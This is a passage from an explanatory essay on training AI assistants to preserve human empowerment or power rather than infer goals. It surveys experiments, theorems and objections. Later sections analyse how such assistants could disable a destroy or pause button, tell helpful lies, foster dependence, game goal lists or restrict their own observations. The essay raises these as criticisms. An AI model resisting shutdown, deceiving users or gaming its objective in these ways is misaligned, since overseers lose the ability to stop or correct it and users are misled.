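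Twenty people each played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. The success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it. Players also agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier (an average of 6.4 out of 7, against 5.55). They rated their own control higher too (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. The copilot mainly steadied the craft, which gave players less control over sideways movement. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing.

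Noise can inflate this substitute. Suppose rooms A and B are 10 metres apart. If a person picks a door at random, the variance of their final position is 25 square metres. With the turntable installed, the variance is still 25, although the person's empowerment has fallen from 1 bit to 0. If the turntable sent people to two places 100 metres apart, the variance would be 2,500, and an assistant that maximised variance would install the turntable. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute assumes noise is small and the same everywhere. Equal noise adds the same amount to every state's score, so it does not change which state scores highest. The assumption may be reasonable for a simulated spacecraft, but on an icy street the noise depends on where the person walks.

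Variance also measures how far apart the options are rather than how many there are. Three rooms in a row, 1 metre apart, have a variance of 0.67, far below the variance of two rooms at opposite ends of a long corridor.

### Effective empowerment

Random actions are a poor guide to what a person will do, and simulating enough of them becomes impractical in large environments. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore dropped the maximum from the definition. Their effective empowerment is the information that people's actions carry about future states under the policy they actually follow:

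$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A^H_t; S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the assistant, $A^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $S^+$ is a state some random number of steps later. A higher $\gamma$ makes that delay longer on average. Because the sum runs over time, the assistant also has a reason to lead the human towards states where their later actions will matter.

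Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference between capacity and effective empowerment with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who stays at the summit has high capacity because every trail remains available. A hiker who walks down different trails on different occasions uses that capacity, which produces effective empowerment.

The training method needs no model of the environment. It has four steps, which the assistant repeats:

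1. The assistant acts alongside the person and records the states, both agents' actions and what happened later.
2. Neural networks learn to tell futures that really followed a given situation from futures that belong to other records. This is called contrastive learning. One network sees the person's action and another does not.
3. The difference between the two networks' scores estimates how much the person's action changed the probability of what happened.
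4. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to make that difference large.

In symbols, the assistant's reward is

$$r = \left(\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\right)^{\top} \psi(s^+) \approx \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

up to a constant. The networks $\phi$ and $\phi'$ represent the situation with and without the person's action $a^H$, and $\psi$ represents the future state. If the person uses A and B equally often, stepping towards B raises the probability of ending up there from 0.5 to 1, and the logarithm of that ratio is 1 bit. On the turntable the ratio is always 1, so the reward is 0.

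Myers and colleagues first tested the two methods on Du and colleagues' grid. With two blocks, both reached similar results, though AvE learned faster. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method did significantly better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. They then used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook trained to imitate another player's behaviour. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

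| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method beat the random assistant by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens. Its advantage over reward inference is less informative, because reward inference was about as good as acting at random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant shows that inferring goals can work far better than it did here.

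In one episode, for example, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot, then added another onion to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. It followed the cook's lead, which may not have been the fastest way to make soup.

These tests used no real people. Myers and colleagues also note that the assistant learns by trial and error and must be able to observe the person's actions. An assistant that can restrict its own observations might raise its score without helping.

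### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between effective empowerment and how well people do. Let $J$ be the average value that the person achieves across all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e} J, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad J \ge \frac{e}{\beta} \sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. The theorem assumes a Boltzmann chooser with reliability $\beta$ whose possible reward functions are spread evenly over all the states. The person and the assistant must also be able to reach every state eventually, and $\gamma$ must be sufficiently close to 1.

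The proof has two main steps. First, over a very long horizon, an observer can learn about the distant future from the person's present action only by learning about their goal, so the action can't give more information about future states than about the goal. Second, a Boltzmann chooser's actions can reveal a lot about their goal only if some actions are clearly better for it than others, and in that case the person will on average choose the better ones.

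Each assumption can fail, and the hall violates the assumption about reaching every state. If people want some states much more than others, the proof needs a correction that favours those states, which requires some knowledge of what people want. Someone who always gives in at the doughnut shop is not a Boltzmann chooser. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, so it isn't clear that it covers the experiments, in which the assistant's standard discount factor was 0.9.

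Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the person's value. With $\beta = 2$, raising effective empowerment from 0.04 to 0.09 raises that bound from 0.27 to 0.41. The person's actual value could meanwhile fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without violating the bound.

Ji, Myers and colleagues proved a different bound in 2026 for an agent that learns a set of skills, then finds out what the reward is and picks the best skill for it. If the reward at each state is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the agent's average reward is at least about half the information, in nats, that its skills carry about future states (1 bit is 0.69 nats). The bound doesn't require every state to be reachable, but it assumes that the agent always picks its best skill.

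Ji and colleagues acknowledge that more information does not always mean more reward. For example, suppose the person is equally likely to want room A, B or C. With two reliable doors, to A and B, empowerment is 1 bit and the person gets the right room two-thirds of the time. With three doors that each lead to their own room 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time, empowerment is only 0.66 bits, but the person gets the right room 80% of the time.

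The gap between empowerment and its benefit can be much larger in continuous spaces. A person who could stand at any of a million distinguishable points within a square centimetre would have about 20 bits of empowerment and almost nothing to gain from it. Ji and colleagues prove that if nearby states have similar rewards, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit stays as small as one likes.

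### Coding assistants that stop at decisions

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often start well, then guess wrong about what the programmer wants and produce a long block that needs fixing. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only what the programmer would predictably have written anyway and then stop.

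The training data are finished programs. The method cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely each possible continuation is, given the text so far. It then keeps the longest piece of the real continuation, $i$ tokens (words or parts of words), for which

$$-\log_2 \hat{\pi}(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

and trains the assistant to produce exactly that piece. The threshold $\eta$ sets how bold the assistant is. At $\eta = 0.32$, the whole piece must have a probability of at least about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three have a joint probability of 0.81 and the assistant learns to stop after them. The programmer then makes the uncertain choice.

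Effective empowerment, here the information that a programmer's next token carries about the later program, can't exceed the entropy of that token. Predictable text has low entropy, so typing it gives the programmer little influence, and the assistant may as well do it. But high entropy doesn't guarantee influence. The name of a temporary variable can be hard to predict and make no difference to the program, and Empower would still leave that choice to the programmer.

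Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 competitive programming questions and tested them on 554 other problems. The language model Gemma-3-27B-it played the programmer in both stages. The comparison assistants included untrained models, with and without a limit on the length of their suggestions, and models trained to produce the next 10 tokens, the next 20 or a random number. The programmer produced correct programs most often with Empower. Its success rate was on average 192% higher than with an assistant trained by ordinary fine-tuning. Empower also did best on a score that falls with each token the programmer has to read or write. It beat the baseline on both measures when another language model played the programmer too, which makes it less likely that the assistant had only learned patterns specific to Gemma.

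Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes each with Empower, using $\eta = 4$, and 15 minutes with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
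| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Ellis and colleagues found significant differences on every measure they tested except relevance. The acceptance rates imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so they preferred the assistant that wrote less for them. This may be because people like to make the important choices themselves, or because they dislike long interruptions. The study did not compare Empower with an assistant that made equally short suggestions but stopped at arbitrary points. Empower did outperform such assistants in the simulations.

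The study also measured what people preferred and how they edited, neither of which directly measures control. An assistant could make programmers feel less interrupted without changing which programs they can write.

### Influence over things nobody wants

Empowerment ignores goals, so it counts influence that is useless to everyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example with four goals, three time steps and an assistant that can set up the environment in either of two ways. In one, the person can reach any of the goals. In the other, the person can reach none of them but has a board of seven switches that do nothing except stay on or off.

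With the switches, the person can flip one of the seven or leave them all alone, which gives eight choices at each step. Over three steps that makes 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goals available, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's capacity would choose the switches and leave the person unable to achieve anything they want.

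The measure does exclude some useless options. Du and colleagues imagine a robot that can open several doors. One is too small for the person, and another leads to the same place as a third, so opening either adds nothing to the person's empowerment. But fifty nearly identical rooms still count as 5.64 bits if the state records which one the person is in. Merging them into one state would again require judging which differences matter.

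Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal. In each environment, they ranked 50 states twice, once by capacity and once by a score based on how likely the person was to achieve each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Capacity is therefore a rough guide when every outcome is a possible goal, but the example with the switches shows that it can be a very poor guide otherwise.

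Effective empowerment avoids this particular mistake. A person trying to reach a goal has no reason to play with the switches, so their actions carry no information about the switches, and the assistant gains nothing by providing them.

### Mistakes and habits

Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment does not account for bounded rationality. With twenty rooms open, capacity is 4.32 bits even for a person with $\beta = 2$, who would find the right room only 28% of the time. If the assistant hangs a false "Locked" sign on B, capacity stays at 1 bit because the door still opens.

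Swapping the controls doesn't change empowerment either. If the handle marked A opens B and the handle marked B opens A, the person's actions carry as much information as before, but anyone who trusts the labels gets the wrong room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a measure of how much events reveal about the person's goal has the same fault. In their example, it is 0.9 bits both when people achieve their goal 90% of the time and when swapped controls mean that they never do. People can learn to use swapped handles, so the loss may be temporary. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) made use of this by also rewarding interfaces that lead people to act consistently, assuming that confusing controls make their commands noisier.

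Effective empowerment treats a mistake as just another choice, even though it starts from what people really do and so seems to answer the objection. When each door always leads to its own room, the information carried by the person's choice equals the entropy of that choice. The table shows the result for four people with A and B open.

| Person | Capacity | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
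| Always wants A and never errs | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always wants A, with β = 2 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Wants A or B equally often and never errs | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would count no loss from locking B for the first person, even though that person might want it next year. This is the contented captive problem again. The assistant could even raise the person's score by taking the labels off the doors, so that they sometimes walked into B by accident. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that producing as much information as possible requires randomness, while people who pursue a goal well tend to act less randomly.

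The measure does better over longer tasks. An erratic person's later steps often undo the earlier ones, so their current action is a poor predictor of where they will end up, and helping them act consistently would raise their score. Averaging over many people with different goals also helps, because the average includes somebody who wants B. Neither longer tasks nor averaging makes the measure distinguish between arriving in B on purpose and by mistake. For that, it would need to include what the person was trying to do.

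### When the assistant knows the goal

An assistant that knows what someone wants can often help more than one that only keeps their options open. Du and colleagues found that in their grid, the assistant with a short and correct list of goals was faster, and they concluded that empowerment is not the best method when the assistant can infer goals accurately.

Maximizing a person's empowerment can also conflict with their goal. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday destination after deciding to have a child, which is no reason for an assistant to discourage them. The copilot hovered for a similar reason, since a spacecraft that has landed can no longer go anywhere. In the hall example, the person has 1.58 bits of empowerment while all three rooms are open and none after entering one, so an assistant that maximized their total empowerment over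 time would keep them standing in the hall. Effective empowerment is less prone to this problem, because a person who never gets anywhere has no effect on future states.

Du and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of help. The assistant could act on its best guess about the goal and switch to increasing empowerment when the person seems stuck. It could also add the two objectives, but the result would depend heavily on $c_{\text{emp}}$, the coefficient on empowerment. With three rooms open, a person with $\beta = 2$ finds the right one 79% of the time. Leaving the choice to them is worth $0.79 + 1.58\,c_{\text{emp}}$, and carrying them to A is worth the probability that they want A. If $c_{\text{emp}}$ is above about 0.13, the assistant will never carry anyone, even a tired person who has just asked to be carried.

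Measuring empowerment before the person asks would avoid this. If the assistant carries people only on request, the person can still reach all three rooms at that point, so their empowerment is the full 1.58 bits.

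## Measuring power for people who make mistakes

Empowerment counts every outcome a person can bring about, whether on purpose or by accident. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure based on how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals, given the mistakes that person makes. In August 2026, they published a revised theory that derives most of the formula from axioms.

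### From possible goals to bits

The calculation needs a list of goals the person might have, each a set of states, and a model of how the person would behave with each goal. Heitzig and Potham allow any such model, but suggest one in which people follow habit some of the time and otherwise act as Boltzmann choosers, with a $\beta$ that can depend on the situation. If $\beta$ is higher when people are rested, an assistant using this model has a reason to ask its questions then.

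The person's capability to attain goal $g$ from state $s$ is then

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended outside } g \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The expectation is over the possible next states $s'$ when the person pursues $g$ and the assistant follows its own planned policy. $C$ is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. If a person has a 90% chance of reaching room B in exactly two steps, and otherwise never gets there, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ their capability is $0.9^2 \times 0.9$, or about 0.73.

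$C$ combines reachability with attainable utility. Like reachability, it discounts by the number of steps, and like attainable utility, it is the value of a reward function, which here gives 1 on arrival and nothing afterwards. But $C$ is calculated for the person, not the assistant, and it uses the route the person would actually take. Because $C$ lies between 0 and 1, no goal can outweigh the others just because its rewards are in larger units.

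The last step combines the capabilities into the person's individual power:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The quantity $2^I$ is the person's effective number of goals, and $\zeta$ sets how much unreliable options count.

### What the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham prove that a few requirements determine the formula for combining the capabilities, except for the choice of unit and the value of $\zeta$.

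| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| The goals' labels don't matter, a better chance at any goal raises power, a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which ranks higher, and unattainable goals add nothing | A sum with one term per goal |
| Moving probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Terms that grow faster than in proportion to $C$ |
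| Multiplying every capability by the same factor doesn't change which state ranks higher | Terms of the form $C^{\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ above 1 |
| When two unrelated situations combine, their powers add up | The logarithm |

As an example of the last requirement, a person who can choose between two rooms and, separately, among three meals has six possible combinations, and $\log_2 6 = \log_2 2 + \log_2 3$.

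The axioms for $C$ are less restrictive and allow other ways of averaging over the next states. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for practical reasons.

The second row of the table is the most debatable. In it, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes. At $\zeta = 1$, both choices are worth 1 bit. At $\zeta = 2$, the choice between coin tosses is worth $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

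Heitzig and Potham recommend $\zeta = 2$, partly for symmetry. A person with full control over $k$ outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If a turntable picks the outcome at random whatever the person does, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which at $\zeta = 2$ is $-\log_2 k$, the exact negative of the value for full control. This symmetry gives little reason to think that people value reliability to this degree.

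The choice of $\zeta$ can change which set of options gives a person more power. At $\zeta = 1$, the effective number of goals is the number of goals multiplied by the person's average success rate. Three doors that each lead to the right room 80% of the time then give 1.26 bits of power, more than the 1 bit from two perfect doors. At $\zeta = 2$, the three unreliable doors give only 0.94 bits, so the two perfect doors rank higher.

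A preference for reliability can also harm people who make many mistakes. Suppose someone choosing between A and B reaches the room they want 65% of the time. At $\zeta = 2$, their power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.65^2)$, or −0.24 bits. If the assistant locks B, the person always ends up in A and has 0 bits, so the assistant would lock the door. But a person who wants B might reasonably prefer a 65% chance of getting there to none. The assistant would lock B whenever the success rate with two doors is below about 71% (a $\beta$ below 0.88). At $\zeta = 1.1$, the threshold falls to 53%.

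### How it relates to empowerment

For a single decision by someone who never errs, with one goal per outcome and $\zeta = 1$, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. For example, the three unreliable doors give 0.66 bits of empowerment and 1.26 bits of individual power. With a larger $\zeta$, individual power is an upper bound on a reduced version of empowerment, which subtracts $\zeta - 1$ times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known.

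The bound fails for people who make mistakes, because mistakes lower their power but not their empowerment. With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 1$, a person with two open rooms has 0.82 bits of power and 1 bit of empowerment, while a person with twenty has 2.49 bits of power and 4.32 bits of empowerment.

Unlike empowerment, individual power also falls when an assistant misleads someone. At $\zeta = 2$, the false "Locked" sign on B lowers power from 0.63 bits to 0 for a person who believes it. Swapping the door handles lowers power to −5.1 bits for a person with $\beta = 2$ who trusts the labels, because they then reach the right room only 12% of the time.

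Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a weaker link between power and empowerment that also holds for unreliable people. When the possible goals are equally likely and don't overlap, a person's power sets a minimum on how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens, and empowerment can't be lower than that minimum. With two rooms, $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 1$, the minimum is 0.47 bits. High power therefore guarantees some empowerment, but the reverse isn't true, as in the example of the board of useless switches.

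### How many doors to open

With $k$ open rooms, no discounting and $\zeta = 2$, a Boltzmann chooser's effective number of goals is

$$2^{I} = k \left(\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}\right)^{2}$$

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{2}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = e^{\beta} - 1$$

For $\beta = 2$ this is about 6.4, and six rooms score very slightly better than seven. For other values of $\zeta$, the best number of rooms is $(e^{\beta} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$. The last column of the next table replaces the Boltzmann chooser with someone who picks at random 24% of the time and does as well as the Boltzmann chooser when there are two rooms.

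| Open rooms | Success rate, β = 2 | Power, β = 2 | Power, random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.63 bits | 0.63 bits |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 bits | 1.08 bits |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1.09 bits | 1.94 bits |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.65 bits | 3.58 bits |

Heitzig and Potham conclude that their assistant will avoid overwhelming people with options, but this conclusion depends on the Boltzmann model. If a person instead makes mistakes at a fixed rate, every extra room gives them more power, so the assistant should open as many as it can.

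Even under the Boltzmann model, the recommended menu is large. Someone with $\beta = 5$, who almost always picks the right door when there are two, would get about 147 doors and find the right one only half the time. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 would halve the number of doors and raise the success rate to two-thirds.

The five actions in the hall now score as follows for a person with $\beta = 2$. A high AUP penalty counts against an action, while high empowerment or power counts in its favour.

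| What the assistant does | AUP penalty before scaling | Person's empowerment | Person's individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | 1 bit | 0.63 bits |
| Clears C | 0.81 | 1.58 bits | 0.89 bits |
| Locks B and keeps the key | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries the person to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens twenty rooms in all | 14.58 | 4.32 bits | 0.65 bits |

(The AUP column uses one auxiliary reward for each of the twenty rooms and assumes that the assistant is back in the hall at the end of its step.)

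AUP does not penalize carrying the person off, because the assistant's own options stay the same. Opening twenty rooms is by far the best of the five actions when measured by empowerment, but barely better than waiting when measured by individual power. Clearing C is the best action by individual power.

Individual power does not favor locking B over carrying the person, although only locking B lets them walk in by themselves. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal. Under that rule, standing in the hall would also be a goal, so locking B would score 1 bit and carrying would still score 0. Their example of the best menu size leaves such goals out, as the table does.

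### Asking again and making promises

Heitzig and Potham use the measure to predict how an assistant would treat orders. Suppose it can do A or B, and the person gives the wrong order a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time. The assistant commits in advance to act only after the person has given the same order $k$ times in a row, and starts again if the orders conflict. Each order takes one step, so the person's capability for either goal is

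$$C = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\varepsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k\left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k - \varepsilon^k\right)}$$

With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, the results are:

| Orders required | Chance of the right result in the end | Capability after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.958 |

The assistant therefore asks for confirmation once. In Heitzig and Potham (2025), it asked twice because that version didn't discount the time taken by the final, successful round. At a discount factor of 0.9, people are too impatient for any confirmation to be worthwhile. More checks help with a higher error rate only up to a point. The best number of orders is three at an error rate of 30% but two at 48%, because a very unreliable person often fails to confirm a correct order.

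The calculation assumes that the assistant accounts only for the person's present power. If it also accounted for later power, it would ask more often, because a person who hasn't yet received A or B can still choose between them. The calculation also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. Confirmation wouldn't help the person who wrongly believes that B is locked, because they would order A every time.

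The measure can also reward an assistant for committing to how it will respond. Suppose one of two unlabelled buttons makes the assistant open room A and the other makes it open room B. A person who can't tell the buttons apart gets the right room half the time and has −1 bit of power, which is less than if the assistant had simply opened A. If the assistant labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a person who never errs has 1 bit, and one with $\beta = 2$ has 0.63 bits.

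Heitzig and Potham prove a general version for a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out. If the assistant can bind itself to a complete policy, and the person has no goals about the commitment itself, the assistant can do no better than to commit at once to what it would have done anyway. The 2025 version reached a similar result by assuming that people expect the worst action still open to the assistant. Heitzig and Potham chose that assumption for the incentive it creates and did not claim it was realistic.

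No assistant could explain a complete policy to anyone. An assistant with only a few buttons would sort the possible goals into groups and give each button the policy that best served one group.

Binding promises could partly address Pettit's worry about friendly doorkeepers, since an assistant that can't refuse to unlock B no longer has power over that door. But under this measure, a promise raises a person's score only by giving them information. If they already know the assistant will open B when asked, a binding promise adds nothing to their score, even though only the promise would protect them if the assistant turned hostile.

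### The pause button and the destroy button

The predictions about shutdown depend on how the assistant weighs the present against the future. In the simplest version for one person, the assistant tries to minimise the expected discounted sum of $1/2^I$, where $2^I$ is the effective number of goals at each step. A brief loss of power then adds little to the sum, but a permanent one adds a great deal.

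The 2025 paper gives the example of a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. The person otherwise has 100 effective goals, and the discount factor is 0.99. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power, but the assistant will supply the pill only if it expects the person to take it less than about once in a million steps.

Heitzig and Potham apply the same reasoning to the assistant's own controls. A person has $y$ effective goals with a working assistant and a smaller number, $x$, without one. The assistant can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. The person can undo a pause but not destruction. Each enabled button adds one effective goal. (In the 2025 paper, $x$ and $y$ are effective numbers of goals. The revised text describes them as power, but its formulas still use the old unit.) The assistant expects the person to pause it on a fraction $p$ of steps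 and to destroy it with probability $q$ on any step when they can.

For most values of these quantities, the assistant enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. Suppose the person has 100 effective goals with the assistant and 90 without it, the discount factor is 0.99, and $p$ is 1%. The revised formulas then imply that the assistant leaves the destroy button working only if $q$ is below about 0.08%.

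Whether the pause button works depends on how useful the assistant is. With the destroy button disabled and the other numbers as before, the formulas give these limits:

| Effective goals with the assistant | Effective goals without it | Largest share of steps paused at which the pause button still works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12% |

So an assistant that people rely on heavily will refuse even a pause button unless it expects them to use it very rarely. This is a serious objection, because people most need to be able to stop the systems they depend on most.

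Heitzig and Potham reply that the assistant behaves this way only when it increases human power as they measure it, so it isn't clear that the behaviour is bad. That would be a fair defence if the measure and the assistant's models were perfect, since destroying the assistant could disempower people, just as destroying a wheelchair disempowers its user. But people usually reach for a destroy button because they suspect that something is wrong with the assistant, and it would decide whether to let them press it using the same calculation that may be faulty.

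The model does not allow for such suspicions because it treats pressing a button as a random event with a fixed probability. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the human's decision gives the robot evidence about whether its plan is good. An assistant that maximises a fixed measure of power learns nothing from the button. If a programming error made it count lost goals as gains, it would disable the button with full confidence, like the faulty system in Carey's example.

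The model also assumes that destruction is final. If people could install a replacement the next day, they would lose about as much from destroying the assistant as from a short pause, and the assistant would have much less reason to prevent its destruction.

As one remedy, Heitzig and Potham propose adding to the system's world model a small chance that the system becomes corrupted and the sign of its score flips. The system then has a reason to leave people a way to stop it, because its model includes a chance that it will one day work to reduce their power. Heitzig and Potham don't calculate how large the assumed risk would have to be for the destroy button to stay on.

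### Helpful lies and dependence

The measure rewards accurate beliefs only when they help people attain their goals. In an example from the 2025 paper, two people, each with a single goal, choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4, and if both defect, with probability 1/6. If only one defects, that person succeeds for certain and the other with probability 1/3. Each does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector, so when their beliefs are correct, one of them succeeds with probability 1/3. An assistant that falsely tells each of them that the other will defect gets both to cooperate, and it scores better than it would by telling the truth.

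A lie can also raise a single person's power, because Boltzmann choosers make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the assistant falsely warns someone with $\beta = 2$ that whichever room they don't want is dangerous, so that they value it at −3 instead of 0, their power rises from 0.63 bits to almost 1.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant predicts. This would discourage the lie about defecting and encourage the assistant to share its predictions. It would not cover the false warning about the rooms, which concerns the world rather than other people. A broader penalty on false beliefs would cover both, but the assistant would need a model of everything its users believe.

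Dependence is a problem because $C$ includes the assistant's help. Suppose the assistant has time either to escort a person to any of three rooms whenever they ask, or to clear room C and label the doors, which raises $\beta$ to 2.7. Escorting gives the person 1.58 bits of power, but only 0.63 if the assistant breaks down, because nobody has cleared room C. Clearing and labeling gives 1.22 bits whether or not the assistant breaks down. An assistant that assumes it will never break down chooses to escort.

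For this problem, Heitzig and Potham recommend having the assistant assume a constant risk of breaking down. If the person faces the same choice at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the labels become the better option once the assumed risk of permanent breakdown is above about 0.45% per step. They propose a rate above $1 - \gamma$, which is 1% here, so their remedy would work in this case. The assistant has to act on this assumed risk even if its designers think it is reliable.

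### Getting the person wrong

All these results depend on the model of how the person behaves. Suppose the assistant believes that a person's $\beta$ is 2 when it is really 1. It opens six rooms, and the person finds the right one 35% of the time and has −0.43 bits of power. With two rooms, they would have had 0.10 bits. If the assistant instead takes a fairly reliable person for a very confused one, it may lock B to protect them from an error they would rarely have made.

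Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about goals and biases raises a deeper difficulty. Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing a person's goal, but they need to know what the person would do with goals they may not have. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link from goals to behaviour the planner, and behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. When A and B are both open, a person who always walks into A has 1 bit of power if they are a perfect planner, 0 bits if they would walk into A whatever they wanted, and minus infinity if they always do the opposite of what they want. Measuring power without assuming what people want therefore still requires assumptions about how well they pursue it.

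Some of those assumptions are easier to defend. Researchers can give volunteers a goal and count how often they reach it, which is harder to do with a person's deepest wishes. But volunteers told to find a room may try less hard than people who care where they end up.

The list of goals also matters. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate world model, or a convenient set of goals, could lead the system into wishful thinking. An assistant that influenced the list could raise its score by splitting one easy goal into fifty. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot could game the choice of goals, and they don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective on its own. One proposal, in an appendix to the revised theory, is to make every state a goal so that nobody has to draw up a list. The result would then depend on how finely the world model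 divides the states, so fifty similar rooms could still count as fifty separate goals.

Heitzig and Potham use soft maximisation as a general protection against such errors. The assistant chooses better-scoring actions more often but not always, with its own reliability parameter $\beta_r$, so that it doesn't push a flawed measure to extremes. But if an assistant with $\beta_r = 5$ judged the five actions in the hall only by the person's immediate power, it would clear C about half the time, and about one time in twenty it would lock B or carry the person off. A lower $\beta_r$ makes such actions more common, while a higher one makes the assistant rely more on the measure.

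Another option is to treat power as a limit. The assistant would serve its user's stated goals but take no action that it expected to lower people's long-term power below its present level. Ordinary instructions would then determine more of what the assistant does, and it would have less reason to increase power for its own sake. However, it might have no permissible action when it expects every available choice to lower people's power.

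### Tests so far

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated person and a goal square. The assistant didn't know the goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

The experiment shows that the calculation can produce useful help without a guess about the goal. Opening the door would also have increased empowerment, so the experiment doesn't show that individual power works better. It also couldn't reveal mistakes in the model of the person, because the simulated person followed that model.

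The revised theory paper reports no trials with people. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real participants and for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. They also promise a companion paper on estimating the measure at scale and testing it.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check based on records of what happened. Let $P$ be the share of episodes in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, $K$ the average number of goals that an episode satisfies, intended or not, and $N$ the number of possible goals. If all the goals are equally likely, what happens reveals at least this many bits about people's goals:

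$$P \log_2 \frac{P}{K/N} + (1-P)\log_2 \frac{1-P}{1-K/N}$$

With three rooms, this is 0.62 bits when people find the right room 79% of the time and 0.18 bits when they find it 58% of the time. A steady fall could warn an operator that users were becoming less able to get where they wanted to go. The number must be read alongside $P$, because it also rises if people are reliably sent to the wrong room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on it, since that would reward the system for corrupting the measurement. Someone also has to record which goal each person was pursuing, information the goal-agnostic approach was meant to do without.

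## When one person's agency costs another's

Suppose a neighbour also uses the hall and has two rooms of their own, D and E. The user can enter A or B, and the blocked door C now leads to three further rooms. The assistant can quickly push the heavy object in front of E, or take much longer to carry it outside. Either way, the user will have five rooms to choose from instead of two. An assistant that measures only the user's options will choose the quicker way, and the neighbour will lose access to E.

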